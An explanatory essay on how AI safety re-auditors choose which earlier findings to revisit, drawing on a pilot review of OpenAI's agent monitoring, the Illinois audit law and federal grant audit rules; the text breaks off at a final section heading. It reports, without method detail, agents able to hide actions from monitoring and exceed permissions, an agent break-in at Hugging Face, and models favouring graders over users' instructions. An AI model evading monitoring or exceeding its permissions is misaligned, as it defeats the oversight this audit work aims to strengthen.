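# Choosing which earlier safety findings to re-examine when an AI developer is audited again

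## What prior findings are and why a re-audit has to choose among them

In an AI safety audit, an outside auditor examines how a developer (a company that trains and deploys AI systems) keeps those systems from causing harm. The auditor records problems and weak practices as findings, and the developer responds with fixes, which auditors call corrective action. A re-audit, a later audit of the same developer, starts with a list of these prior findings. Many will be closed, meaning that they are recorded as resolved, whether or not anyone independent has checked. The auditor usually doesn't have time to re-examine every finding, so they choose some and accept the record for the rest.

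A 2026 review at OpenAI produced such a list. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI, tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) inside the company. They wanted to estimate how much agent activity the system covered and whether agents could disable it or get around it, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. Each group sent one researcher. The Straits Times reported in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* that the two had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, had company escorts on site, and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

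The groups announced on 22 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities. An agent could have hidden many of its actions from the monitoring system, and could perhaps have acted with wider permissions than its restrictions allowed. According to CNA, the researchers also estimated that the system could cover only 75 to 94 per cent of the traffic from agents inside the company that ran on models at least as strong as GPT-5.5. OpenAI told the groups that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said that they had not verified the fixes.

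There is no public sign that anyone outside OpenAI verified them in the following month, though someone could have done so privately. As of 23 November, METR's list of posts had one entry later than the pilot, and it was about Anthropic. OpenAI has "preliminarily agreed" to another METR assessment of its monitoring, according to a company announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If that assessment goes ahead, METR will have to decide how much of it to devote to the July flaws and how much to looking for new ones.

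### Audits, model evaluations and the parts of a finding

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of a leading AI developer as "rigorous third-party verification" of the developer's safety and security claims, and an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. So an auditor has to check the developer against a claim the company has made, its own written policy, a regulation, or accepted industry practice.

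A model evaluation is usually narrower than an audit. Researchers give an AI system questions or scenarios and analyse the responses to learn what it can do or to look for bad behaviour, as NPR explains in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in this way. OpenAI gave METR access to two versions of the model and its raw chain of thought (the reasoning text the model writes before it answers), along with a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published post. This kind of evaluation can measure a model's skill at software tasks, but it cannot show whether anybody at the company reads the alerts when the model misbehaves. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging a whole organisation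 from one component, and point out that a system can do harm even if the company never releases it to the public.

Audits and evaluations overlap in practice. NPR counts tests of a company's safety protocols as evaluations too, and the pilot at OpenAI falls somewhere between the two, since the researchers read internal code and documents but looked at only one system. For a re-audit, what the earlier reviewers recorded matters more than what their work was called, so a problem from an evaluation or an incident review belongs on the list of prior findings just as much as one from a formal audit.

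Auditors conventionally write a finding in five parts. The criterion is the standard that should be met, and the condition is what the auditor observed. The cause is the reason for the gap between them, the effect is the harm or risk that follows from the gap, and the recommendation is what the auditor thinks the organisation should do about it.

NPR reported a case that fits this pattern, although nobody wrote it up as an audit finding. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, evaluated OpenAI's Astra model before its release. The criterion would be AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside evaluations, under which an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. The condition was that OpenAI agreed to five business days and SecureBio received four. The effect was that SecureBio cut the scope of its assessment. Daniel Kokotajlo,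 a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the cause across the field is that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He recommends a legal mandate that also settles how extensive an evaluation must be.

A fix can remove the condition without removing its cause. OpenAI could remove the condition by giving SecureBio 20 days for its next model. But if Kokotajlo is right about the cause, the short deadlines would return with the next hurried release, or with an evaluator who has less standing to complain. A later auditor would then report a repeat finding (a problem found again after an earlier audit reported it). An auditor who is given only the condition could not foresee this.

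A finding is also hard to close when it has no stated criterion. The public accounts of the pilot give an estimate of monitoring coverage, 75 to 94 per cent, but no target for OpenAI. If a second reviewer measured 96 per cent, coverage would have risen, but the reviewer would have to find a target elsewhere or make one up to decide whether to close the finding. The full record may well contain a target. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI received a 61-page internal report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI had the right to redact, and could not independently disclose the redactions. A new auditor working from the published summary would therefore choose among the findings knowing much less about each one than the people who made it.

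### Findings about models, safeguards and company practices

Prior findings cover different subjects, which affects how they go out of date. Some concern a model's behaviour. For example, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a finding from Apollo's earlier joint work with OpenAI that, as reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues, models can increasingly favour the preferences of the grader that scores them over the user's instructions. Other findings, such as the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, concern safeguards, which are technical or organisational measures meant to prevent harm. Still others concern company practices, such as how long a developer allows for outside testing before a release.

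A developer may retire the model that a finding was about. The successor may still have the problem if the training that caused it has not changed, so retirement is a poor reason to drop the finding. Safeguards can change even during an assessment. METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring as it existed on and before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it during the three-week exercise. Practices tend to change more slowly. Because these rates differ, Brundage and colleagues propose periodic deep assessments for governance and safety culture, reviews triggered by events such as new releases and serious incidents, and continuous automated monitoring for the parts that change fastest.

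A developer may respond to a finding without changing what the original test measured. If an evaluation shows that a model is very capable at hacking or biology, the developer may leave the capability in place and make the system decline certain requests from the general public, a response that NPR describes. An auditor who repeated the original capability test would find the same capability and learn nothing about whether the refusals work. To re-examine such a finding, the auditor has to test the safeguard the developer added.

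### What a re-examination can ask

The most basic question is whether the developer made the fix at all. For the monitoring flaws, answering it means finding the changed code or setting and confirming that it is running in the systems that had the flaw. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities, which means that it made the fixes and, on a generous reading, that they work. Its statement covers only vulnerabilities affecting production safeguards, so a re-auditor would want to know whether the 61-page report lists any others and what became of them. Much outside assessment currently goes no further than company claims like this one. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, with auditors relying more on information from the company at the lower levels, and they place the best current practice at the lowest level.

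A developer can make exactly the change it promised and still leave the problem in place, for instance by blocking the one route that the reviewers demonstrated while a neighbouring route stays open. Auditors therefore need to test the repaired system to find out whether the fix works. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative outside the specific settings of the test. A patch that withstands the original attack may still fail against others, so how much an auditor can conclude depends on how widely they varied the attack.

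A fix may also fail to last. An engineer may restore an old setting, a new product may bypass the repaired component, or the developer may train a new model in which the old behaviour returns. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion that was accurate when the auditor reached it can become misleading "within days or weeks". They want audit findings to state the conditions under which they are valid and to lapse when the underlying assumptions stop holding. Their warning also applies to the conclusion that a problem is "fixed", since that too describes a system at a certain date.

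An auditor has to ask separately whether a fix was made, whether it worked, and whether it still works. Evidence that a patch worked in September shows that OpenAI had made it by then, but not that it still works in March. If the auditor finds that nobody made the fix, there is nothing left to test. An auditor can therefore start by checking whether the fix was made, which takes the least work, and go on to the other questions only if it was. For a minor finding, the auditor may decide to stop after that first check. Choosing what to re-examine therefore includes deciding how thoroughly to check each finding.

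### Why the auditor has to select

The field of AI evaluation consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, Andrew Freedman told NPR. Freedman heads Fathom, a nonprofit that has pushed legislation for independent verification of AI companies. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months for work including studies of autonomous capabilities, evaluations of monitoring systems, risk assessments and incident investigations. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, for over $5 billion. That price for a single evaluator would be about 70 times what METR raised in those six months, though the report is second-hand and a possible purchase price is not an operating budget.

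After OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, three researchers investigated. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they rated as significantly worse than human researchers'. A re-auditor who inherits findings from such an investigation has some reason to re-examine the findings as well as the fixes.

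On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* a larger effort with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and the research lab Transluce. Their staff will be embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the developer with access to its internal systems and people. Apollo Research will send six people for four months. The pilot took two people three weeks, or six person-weeks, to review a single monitoring system. At that rate, Apollo's team could complete one such review per week, or about 17 during its stay, if it did nothing else.

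Nobody outside OpenAI can say how long its list of old problems is. California's attorney general, who sued the company in November, called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That figure is a litigant's allegation, and incidents are not the same as audit findings, since several could share one cause. Still, if each needed a review the size of the pilot, a team of six would be busy for 80 weeks. Retesting a known flaw should be quicker than discovering it, perhaps by a lot, but the total would have to fall to less than a quarter of that to fit into Apollo's four months, which are already set aside for investigating whether models try to subvert the controls placed on them.

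More money would only partly help. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably dealt with the companies during their careers, so few assessors are both competent and independent. Limited access also restricts what assessors can examine. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the new assessors have very narrow scopes and that none of them can read OpenAI's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they may ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. The list of findings also grows with every engagement. Between March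 and November 2026, METR published the results of two exercises against developers' monitoring systems, four reviews of Anthropic's reports on its own risks, and two evaluations of models before release. Both monitoring exercises found new vulnerabilities.

An auditor choosing which findings to re-examine can err by trusting a fix that has failed or by spending scarce time on one that works. Suppose METR's next monitoring assessment at OpenAI also lasts three weeks. If the assessors don't test the patches and one of them doesn't work, agents may keep escaping the monitoring while OpenAI believes it is watching them, and other misbehaviour that the monitoring should have caught may also go unseen. If the assessors spend a week testing the patches and they all work, they have lost a third of their time for finding new flaws in a system that OpenAI has enlarged since July.

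With a fixed amount of time, reducing either risk tends to increase the other. The auditor and the client can both see when a week turned up nothing, but a failed fix that nobody checked stays hidden until an incident or a repeat finding exposes it. For this reason, an auditor whose reputation depends on new discoveries will probably re-examine too little. Even when the patches are sound, a week spent checking them replaces the developer's word on those findings with independent evidence, and gives some indication of how far to believe the developer about the fixes the auditor had no time to check.

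## What AI audit laws and proposals say about revisiting earlier findings

Illinois is the first US state whose AI law requires independent audits of developers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The state Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had safety and reporting laws for large AI developers. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois went significantly further than either state by requiring an annual audit.

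The audits begin in 2028, so the first re-audits under the law should come in 2029. The law does not require the 2029 auditor to revisit the 2028 auditor's findings. The 2029 auditor will be able to read the earlier report, though, and some of the law's other rules affect how much they can use it.

### What an Illinois auditor must report

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit duty to "large frontier developers". These are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident involving a model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion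 of property, for example through a weapon of mass destruction or a model that evades its developer's control.

The framework must cover ten subjects, including the security of unreleased models, the response to serious incidents, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around the systems meant to oversee it. The developer must comply with its framework, and the auditor checks whether it has done so and whether it has met the Act's other framework and disclosure requirements.

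The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* takes this to mean no interest apart from the fee. The fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied". It must describe any material deviations, explain why they occurred, and give any recommendations for improving the developer's policies and processes. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have real authority over compliance. Finally, it must list who took part in the audit, what conflicts of interest they had, which methods they used and what kinds of information they reviewed. The lead auditor signs the report.

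This list includes four of the five conventional parts of a finding: the criterion (the Act or the framework), the condition (the deviation), something like a cause (the explanation), and possibly a recommendation. It omits the effect, since the auditor need not describe what harm a deviation could cause. An auditor who wanted to rank the 2028 deviations by danger a year later would have little information except that somebody had judged each of them material.

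The report also does not have to include a deadline or plan for correcting a deviation, or the developer's response. An auditor who reads only the 2028 report in 2029 may therefore learn what went wrong but not what the developer promised to do about it.

Many earlier findings will never appear in such a report, because only a departure from the Act or the framework counts as a deviation. For example, METR and Redwood found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. A system covering 75 per cent of those agents' traffic might comply if OpenAI's framework promised only to monitor internal agents, while a system covering 94 per cent would fall short if the framework promised 95 per cent. The developer writes much of the standard that the auditor applies, and a vague framework will produce few deviations. Brundage and colleagues see the same weakness in existing regulation generally, which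 mostly requires companies to have some kind of safety policy and contains few substantive standards. They would have auditors also apply industry best practice, which would add more problems to the list.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act. The developer may remove material to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of material it removed and explain why, as far as those concerns allow.

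A developer has an obvious reason to redact a precise description of a weakness in its monitoring system, at least until it has fixed the weakness. Outsiders may then be unable to tell whether the 2029 auditor looked at it again. State officials may be unable to tell either, because the Act lets them request the report but allows the same redactions in their copy.

### What next year's auditor inherits

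The 2029 auditor will have better access to the 2028 report than the public. The developer must give its auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act, such as the 2028 report. The developer must also keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterwards, so it should still exist when a new auditor asks for it.

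The evidence behind the report may be harder to find. For security reasons, the developer can restrict note-taking and stop an auditor from copying, keeping or removing materials. The Illinois General Assembly did not require a departing auditor to pass working papers to a successor. A new auditor would have the old report's description of methods, which may be enough to repeat an interview or a document review, but perhaps not an attack on a monitoring system, where success can depend on the exact sequence of steps.

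Since the auditor has to assess compliance afresh every year, some uncorrected deviations will come up again without any special rule. If a developer has failed to publish a required document and still hasn't published it a year later, any competent auditor will notice. But an annual audit of the same requirement is a weaker check than re-examining the particular failure. Suppose the 2028 auditor finds that a developer released a model without first reviewing whether its safeguards were adequate, which its framework required. The developer responds by adding a step to its release checklist. In 2029 the auditor looks at two of the six models released since then, finds a completed review for both, and reports compliance. One of the other four might have been released in a hurry without the review. An auditor who started from the old deviation would have looked for the most hurried release and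 checked whether the new step had delayed it until the review was done.

A deviation can also disappear because the developer changes the standard. The Act allows a developer to modify its framework but requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. A company that missed a monitoring target in 2028 could lower the target and comply in 2029 without changing its system. The change would be public, and the company might have good reasons for it, but an auditor who compared the company only with its current framework would find no deviation and have no reason to mention that the original problem remained. To catch this, the auditor has to read the earlier report alongside both versions of the framework.

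The best legal argument for a duty to follow up rests on another clause, which requires audits to be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". If accepted standards oblige auditors to check on earlier findings, the clause might make that obligation part of Illinois law. But the Act doesn't name a standard. The first half of the phrase comes from financial auditing, and according to Brundage and colleagues there is no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed set of criteria for auditing frontier AI. An auditor could cite the clause to justify re-examining old deviations, and a developer would struggle to object, but it would also be hard to fault an auditor under the clause for ignoring them.

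The penalties put more pressure on the developer than on the auditor. The Illinois General Assembly set a maximum civil penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have the audit done and failing to comply with the company's own framework. Ignoring an auditor's recommendation is not listed as a violation, though it could lead a developer to go on violating its framework. Only the attorney general can sue. Even the higher penalty is less than 0.6 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company covered, so the embarrassment of a published repeat finding may matter more to a developer than the fine. For embarrassment to be a deterrent, the auditor has to recognise the finding as a repeat and write that down.

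Developers also face penalties for materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk or whether they comply with their frameworks. A company that announced a fix it never made could be liable. The rule exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, which would probably cover a company that installed a patch, tested it sensibly and wrongly concluded that it worked. The law therefore gives a re-auditor somewhat more reason to believe that a developer made the fix it announced, but provides much weaker support for believing that the fix works.

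Illinois could later add a rule on following up earlier findings. From January 2029 the state agency must send the legislature and the governor an annual report that includes any changes it recommends to the Act. By then it should have received redacted reports from the first round of audits, so it could see how many deviations there were and how serious they looked. Federal audits could also replace the Illinois ones, because a developer may comply by meeting a federal standard that the agency has designated as equivalent or stricter. To count as equivalent, that standard would have to require independent audits, but it would not need a rule on earlier findings, since Illinois has none.

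### Voluntary codes, contracts and security certificates

In Europe, developers may choose to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which gives them a presumption of conformity with the EU's AI Act. According to Brundage and colleagues, signatories must undergo independent external evaluations, including after a model has gone on the market, to the extent that they can find qualified assessors. Many developers had signed by January 2026, with the notable exceptions of Meta and the Chinese companies. An assessor could use an evaluation after release to test whether an old problem persists, but may choose to test for a new one instead, especially if a different organisation reported the old problem.

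The code also contains criteria for deciding when one model is "similarly safe" to another. Brundage and colleagues think auditors will eventually need comparable criteria for changes to whole products. A re-auditor could use such criteria when a developer has retired the model that a finding was about. If the successor is similar enough for the developer to rely on the old model's favourable results, the unfavourable results carry over too.

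Outside such codes and laws, most assessments with access to internal information are done under a contract between the developer and the evaluator. They negotiate each contract separately and usually keep its terms confidential, though OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements for pre-release testing. Developers have considerable influence over the timing and scope of the work and over what the evaluator can publish. The same is likely true for evaluators embedded in a company. Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI, for example, are for studying whether models try to subvert the controls placed on them, so an unrelated finding from an earlier review would be out of scope.

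Under a contract, an evaluator re-examines an earlier finding if both parties agree to include it or if the evaluator has enough freedom to add it. A developer may want a retest because customers and regulators trust independent confirmation of a fix more than the developer's own announcement. If it suspects the fix is weak, it may prefer that the evaluator spend time elsewhere. Evaluators have reason not to push for a retest, since their access to future models depends on staying on good terms with the company.

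Security certification is an older kind of repeated audit. Some leading AI developers already hire conventional security auditors, for instance to report on their controls under SOC 2, a framework for companies that handle customers' data. Schemes such as ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, require certified organisations to maintain their controls continuously and correct weaknesses as conditions change. Other industries have more specific rules about rechecking weaknesses found at the previous audit. Brundage and colleagues consider conventional security auditing mature, but find that assessments of AI-specific security, such as the protection of model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) or resistance to adversarial inputs, are far less developed. A current security certificate is therefore little evidence of whether an AI agent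 can still hide its actions from a monitoring system.

### A proposal for conclusions that lapse

The most complete proposal for auditing AI developers, by Brundage and colleagues, contains several tools for deciding what to revisit, including a scale of four assurance levels. It doesn't combine them into a rule about earlier findings.

At the lowest level, an audit takes a few weeks to a few months and covers one AI system. The auditors can query several versions of the model and see limited internal information, but they accept the company's statements largely at face value. They could retest a model's old misbehaviour themselves, but they would mostly have to take the developer's word that it had fixed a problem with company practice. Brundage and colleagues estimate that such an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, and stress that all their cost estimates are very uncertain.

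An audit at the second level lasts months, costs perhaps $1 million or more, and rests mainly on evidence that the auditors gather directly. They receive information about previous incidents, read records of decisions, interview staff in several departments and repeat a sample of the company's evaluations. They also confirm that the model they are testing is the one the company has deployed. This access lets them answer most of the questions that arise in re-examining a fix. They would still miss problems in systems they had not sampled, so they would have to choose carefully which earlier findings to re-examine.

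The need to choose which findings to re-examine would shrink at the third level, where auditors stay for several years, can examine anything in the company and run automated monitoring. The monitoring should detect changes that invalidate earlier conclusions, so auditors would know which findings need attention. The fourth level adds protection against a company that is actively trying to deceive its auditors. Brundage and colleagues think the third level is very difficult at present and the fourth infeasible. They recommend the first as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Auditors will therefore be working at the first two levels for the next few years and will have to choose which findings to re-examine.

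Another approach is to match how often something is assessed to how quickly it changes, with in-depth governance assessments once or twice a year and continuous automated checks on the configuration of deployed systems. By this measure, the annual Illinois audit suits a finding about who has the authority to stop a release much better than one about the settings of a monitoring system. Engineers could correct the settings, then break them during an upgrade and fix them again between two audits, and both auditors would find them in order.

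The idea most relevant to re-examination is that conclusions should lapse after a material change. Each certification would list its conditions, such as the model version, the safety configuration and how the company deploys the system, and would define a material change. After such a change, the certification would be flagged or downgraded until somebody reviewed it. Suppose METR verified OpenAI's monitoring patches for agents running on one model, and recorded the model and the configuration. If OpenAI then moved its agents to a new model, the conclusion that the patches worked would lapse, and METR would know which fixes to test again.

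How well this works would depend on how "material change" is defined. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on what should trigger a new certification, and that AI systems change more often than most regulated products, sometimes in subtle ways. If the triggers are too sensitive, a single model update could cause every conclusion to lapse, again leaving the auditor with more to re-examine than time allows, but if they are too lax, a fix could fail without anyone checking it. The proposal also relies partly on companies to tell auditors about upcoming changes.

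A system of lapsing conclusions has a more basic gap, because a conclusion can lapse only if an auditor has reached one. When a developer announces a fix and nobody independent checks it, there is no certification to downgrade, and the finding stays closed however much the system changes. OpenAI's monitoring patches were in this position in November 2026, as far as the public record shows. Auditors following such a system would return to fixes that someone had once verified and skip the unverified ones, which are on average more doubtful. An auditor could close this gap by treating every unverified fix as though its conclusion had already lapsed.

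Brundage and colleagues would let the auditor choose the methods, set the criteria for success and adjust the scope as the work proceeds, because a narrow scope lets a company meet its commitments in form while serious risks go unexamined. An auditor could therefore revisit earlier findings but wouldn't have to. They expect a standard audit to include scoping, access, evidence gathering, analysis, verification, continuous monitoring and reporting, with no separate stage for following up the last audit. They do include reports and notes from earlier audits among the information a company may provide. These notes would help an Illinois auditor who might otherwise lack evidence, if the earlier auditor was allowed to keep notes.

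The reporting rules that Brundage and colleagues propose would make omissions easier to see. An audit report should state which risks or types of information the auditor left out and why, for example because of limited resources or because the company denied access. Auditors could also list the individual findings they accepted without checking. If a developer withheld information without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. For example, if the developer gave no such justification for refusing to show a patch, the auditor would no longer assume that the patch existed.

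Brundage and colleagues expect auditors and developers to collaborate, with companies able to fix problems before the results are published. This gets problems fixed sooner, but it could make the list of prior findings less complete. A problem fixed in the last week of an audit may appear in the report as resolved, or not appear at all, even though the fix has had little time to fail. To find such problems, a re-auditor will need the draft findings and the company's responses to them, which Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document.

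Two of the lessons that Brundage and colleagues draw from other industries favour independent checks on fixes. Security testers who attack a company's systems with its permission often work in several rounds, so that they can attack again after the company has made repairs. In aviation, before two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, the US regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing itself certified 96 per cent of the aircraft's parts. In internal surveys, 39 per cent of the employees assigned to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from management. An AI developer that closes its own findings is in a similar position, because the people who judge the fix work for the company that wants to move on. Brundage and colleagues also propose an oversight body that would set standards for AI auditors and inspect their work. If governments created one, it could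 require auditors to follow up earlier findings without waiting for a legislature to change the law.

The table compares the arrangements by how far they settle the choice of what to revisit.

| Arrangement | Who selects the earlier findings | What the auditor must revisit | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act, audits from 2028 (Illinois General Assembly) | The auditor | Compliance with the framework and disclosure requirements every year, but no particular earlier deviation | Whether anyone checks the fixes, and by when the developer must make them |
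| California and New York laws (Levi and colleagues) | No annual independent auditor exists to select them | Nothing, because the laws do not require an annual independent audit | Any follow-up of findings from voluntary assessments |
| Negotiated assessments of developers (Brundage and colleagues) | The developer and the evaluator, through the scope of the contract | Whatever the contract specifies | Usually the terms themselves, which are confidential |
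| Proposed frontier AI audits (Brundage and colleagues) | The auditor, who may adjust the scope during the work | Conclusions whose stated conditions no longer hold | Fixes that nobody has verified, and what counts as a material change |

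## How other regulated industries decide what to revisit

The Illinois Act requires an audit every year but lets the auditor ignore last year's findings. Auditors of US federal grants, by contrast, must follow up every earlier finding, and past results help determine which grant programmes they test in depth. The general standards for auditing US government bodies require follow-up only of findings that matter to the current audit. Companies that certify management systems return to their clients every year and ask about problems left over from the last visit.

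### Federal grants: a list of every earlier finding

*Audit Requirements* (eCFR, 2024), a set of US federal regulations, requires a state, city, university or nonprofit that spends $1 million or more in federal awards in a year to have an auditor check how it used the money. The rules don't apply to for-profit organisations, so most AI developers fall outside them, but a regulator could adapt the follow-up procedure to a company.

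When an audit ends, the grant recipient writes a plan that gives, for each finding, the action it will take, the expected completion date, and the person responsible. If it disagrees with a finding, it must explain why in detail. The federal agency that awarded the grant then has six months to decide whether to uphold the finding and what the recipient must do. For the next audit, the recipient prepares a summary schedule of prior audit findings, which gives the status of every finding from the last audit and of older ones that are still open. Each entry includes the auditor's reference number and the year the problem first arose, so a reader can see how long it has gone on.

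The recipient only has to say that it took corrective action if it has fully corrected a finding. If it has not corrected the finding, or has corrected only part of it, it must explain why the problem recurred and describe what it has done and what it plans to do. It must also explain any significant difference between its fix and the one in its plan. The auditor can therefore compare the fix with the plan, which an Illinois auditor may be unable to do.

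The auditor must follow up on every earlier finding, even one about a programme that the new audit doesn't otherwise test. eCFR's *Standards and scope of audit* includes in this work an assessment of "the reasonableness of the summary schedule", which lists the earlier findings and their status. If the auditor concludes that the list materially misrepresents the status of a finding, the auditor must report that as a new finding. Suppose OpenAI gave METR a list that marked every July monitoring flaw as patched, and METR found one of them still open. METR would report the flaw again, along with the error in the list. That error would be a reason to doubt the other entries, including those METR had no time to check.

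Deciding whether a list is reasonable takes much less work than verifying every fix on it, and the follow-up rule doesn't specify how much evidence the auditor needs for each entry. Suppose an AI auditor has six person-weeks, as the pilot at OpenAI did, and inherits 20 findings. Spending half a day on each would take two person-weeks, leaving four for everything else. Spending two days on each would take eight, more than the whole engagement. An auditor can therefore cover every finding only by checking most of them lightly. Light checks may be enough for a grant, since receipts and payroll records can often show whether a university has corrected a spending error. Half a day might be enough to confirm that a patch to a monitoring system is running, but probably not to test it with attacks.

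Findings also leave the list quickly. Once the recipient has listed a finding as corrected, it can omit it from the following year's list. The auditor has to label a new finding as a repeat only if the same problem appeared in the previous audit. If a university corrected a 2026 finding in 2027 and the problem came back in 2029, the 2029 auditor would not have to connect the two. An AI developer may replace a model or rebuild its monitoring within a year, so a fix has many chances to fail after the finding has left the list. An AI version of the rule would need to keep closed findings on the list for longer, with the date each fix was last checked.

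A finding can leave the list without a fix if the recipient argues that it no longer warrants action. Under the eCFR, one valid reason is that two years have passed since the recipient submitted the audit report, the agency is not following up the finding, and the agency never issued a decision on it. The agency should have decided within six months, so a finding can lapse this way only after officials have neglected it. Illinois does not require any official to rule on an auditor's findings. If the state copied this clause, a developer could drop any deviation after two years unless officials were pursuing it.

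The recipient sends the list, the plan and the auditor's report to a national clearinghouse, which normally publishes them. A senior official of the recipient signs a statement that the information is accurate and complete. The auditor must keep the audit documentation for at least three years and give federal agencies access to it. These provisions should make false entries easier to catch, but the text of the regulation doesn't show how often auditors catch them.

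### How past results decide which grants get full testing

Auditors follow up all the findings, but they test only some grant programmes in full. In a full test, they test the recipient's controls and give an opinion on whether it complied with the terms of the grant. They first identify the large programmes, which are those above $3 million if the organisation spends between $100 million and $1 billion of federal money. They must test each large programme in full unless it qualifies as low-risk. They then look for high-risk programmes among the smaller ones, but they need not identify more than a quarter of the number of low-risk large programmes. Finally, they add programmes until those tested account for at least 40 per cent of the federal money spent.

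Suppose a university spends $200 million and has 12 large programmes, eight of them low-risk. The auditor tests the other four and looks for up to two high-risk programmes among the smaller ones. If these six account for $60 million, the auditor must add programmes worth another $20 million to reach 40 per cent of the university's spending.

A large programme can count as low-risk only if an auditor tested it in full in at least one of the last two annual audits and the most recent audit found no serious problem in it. A programme that passed in 2026 can therefore go without a full test in 2027 and 2028, but the auditor must test it again in 2029. This lets auditors spread their work over three years while still testing every large programme at least once in that time.

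A serious problem interrupts the rotation, and the auditor must test the programme in full the next year. eCFR lists three kinds of serious problem: a material weakness in the programme's controls (the more severe of two grades), an auditor's opinion on the programme that is not clean, and questioned costs above 5 per cent of the programme's federal money.

Auditors have more discretion over weaker signs of trouble. For a large programme, they must consider whether follow-up results, or changes in staff or systems, point to significantly greater risk. For a smaller one, earlier findings suggest higher risk, especially if the recipient hasn't corrected them. A recent change in the programme's rules or a long gap since the last full test may also suggest higher risk. One sign is rarely enough for auditors to classify a smaller programme as high-risk, unless it is a known control weakness or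 compliance problem.

A clean record reduces the amount of testing required. An organisation needs full tests covering only 20 per cent of its federal money if, for two years running, it has met conditions that include submitting annual audits on time and having no material weaknesses. For the university, the minimum would fall from $80 million to $40 million. This gives the organisation a reason to fix its problems, but also a reason to prefer an auditor who finds few of them. The regulation offers some protection against lenient auditors. Organisations must ask prospective auditors for their latest peer review report, and federal agencies check the quality of selected audits. An AI regulator that rewarded clean records would need similar protection, particularly where the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as in Illinois.

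If the auditor has followed and documented the procedure, the regulation presumes that their choice of programmes is correct. A federal agency can challenge that choice only if the auditor clearly used the rules improperly. An agency worried about a programme can still advise auditors about its risk, or ask for a full test and pay the extra cost. An AI regulator with the same power could pay to have a fix it distrusted re-examined and leave the rest of the audit to the auditor.

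An AI auditor could apply the rotation to areas such as agent monitoring, the security of model weights and release decisions. A serious flaw in monitoring would require a deep test of that area the next year, while areas that had passed would be tested in turn. The 40 per cent minimum would be harder to adapt, because AI safety has no common unit like the dollar. An auditor can measure the share of agent traffic that a monitoring system covers, but cannot add it to a share of release decisions.

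Three years is also a long time to leave an AI safeguard untested. The grant rules partly address this, since a change in systems can disqualify a programme from low-risk status. But AI developers change their systems so often that few areas would qualify as low-risk if an auditor applied the same test strictly. Brundage and colleagues had the same difficulty when defining a material change.

### Government audits: findings that matter to the current audit

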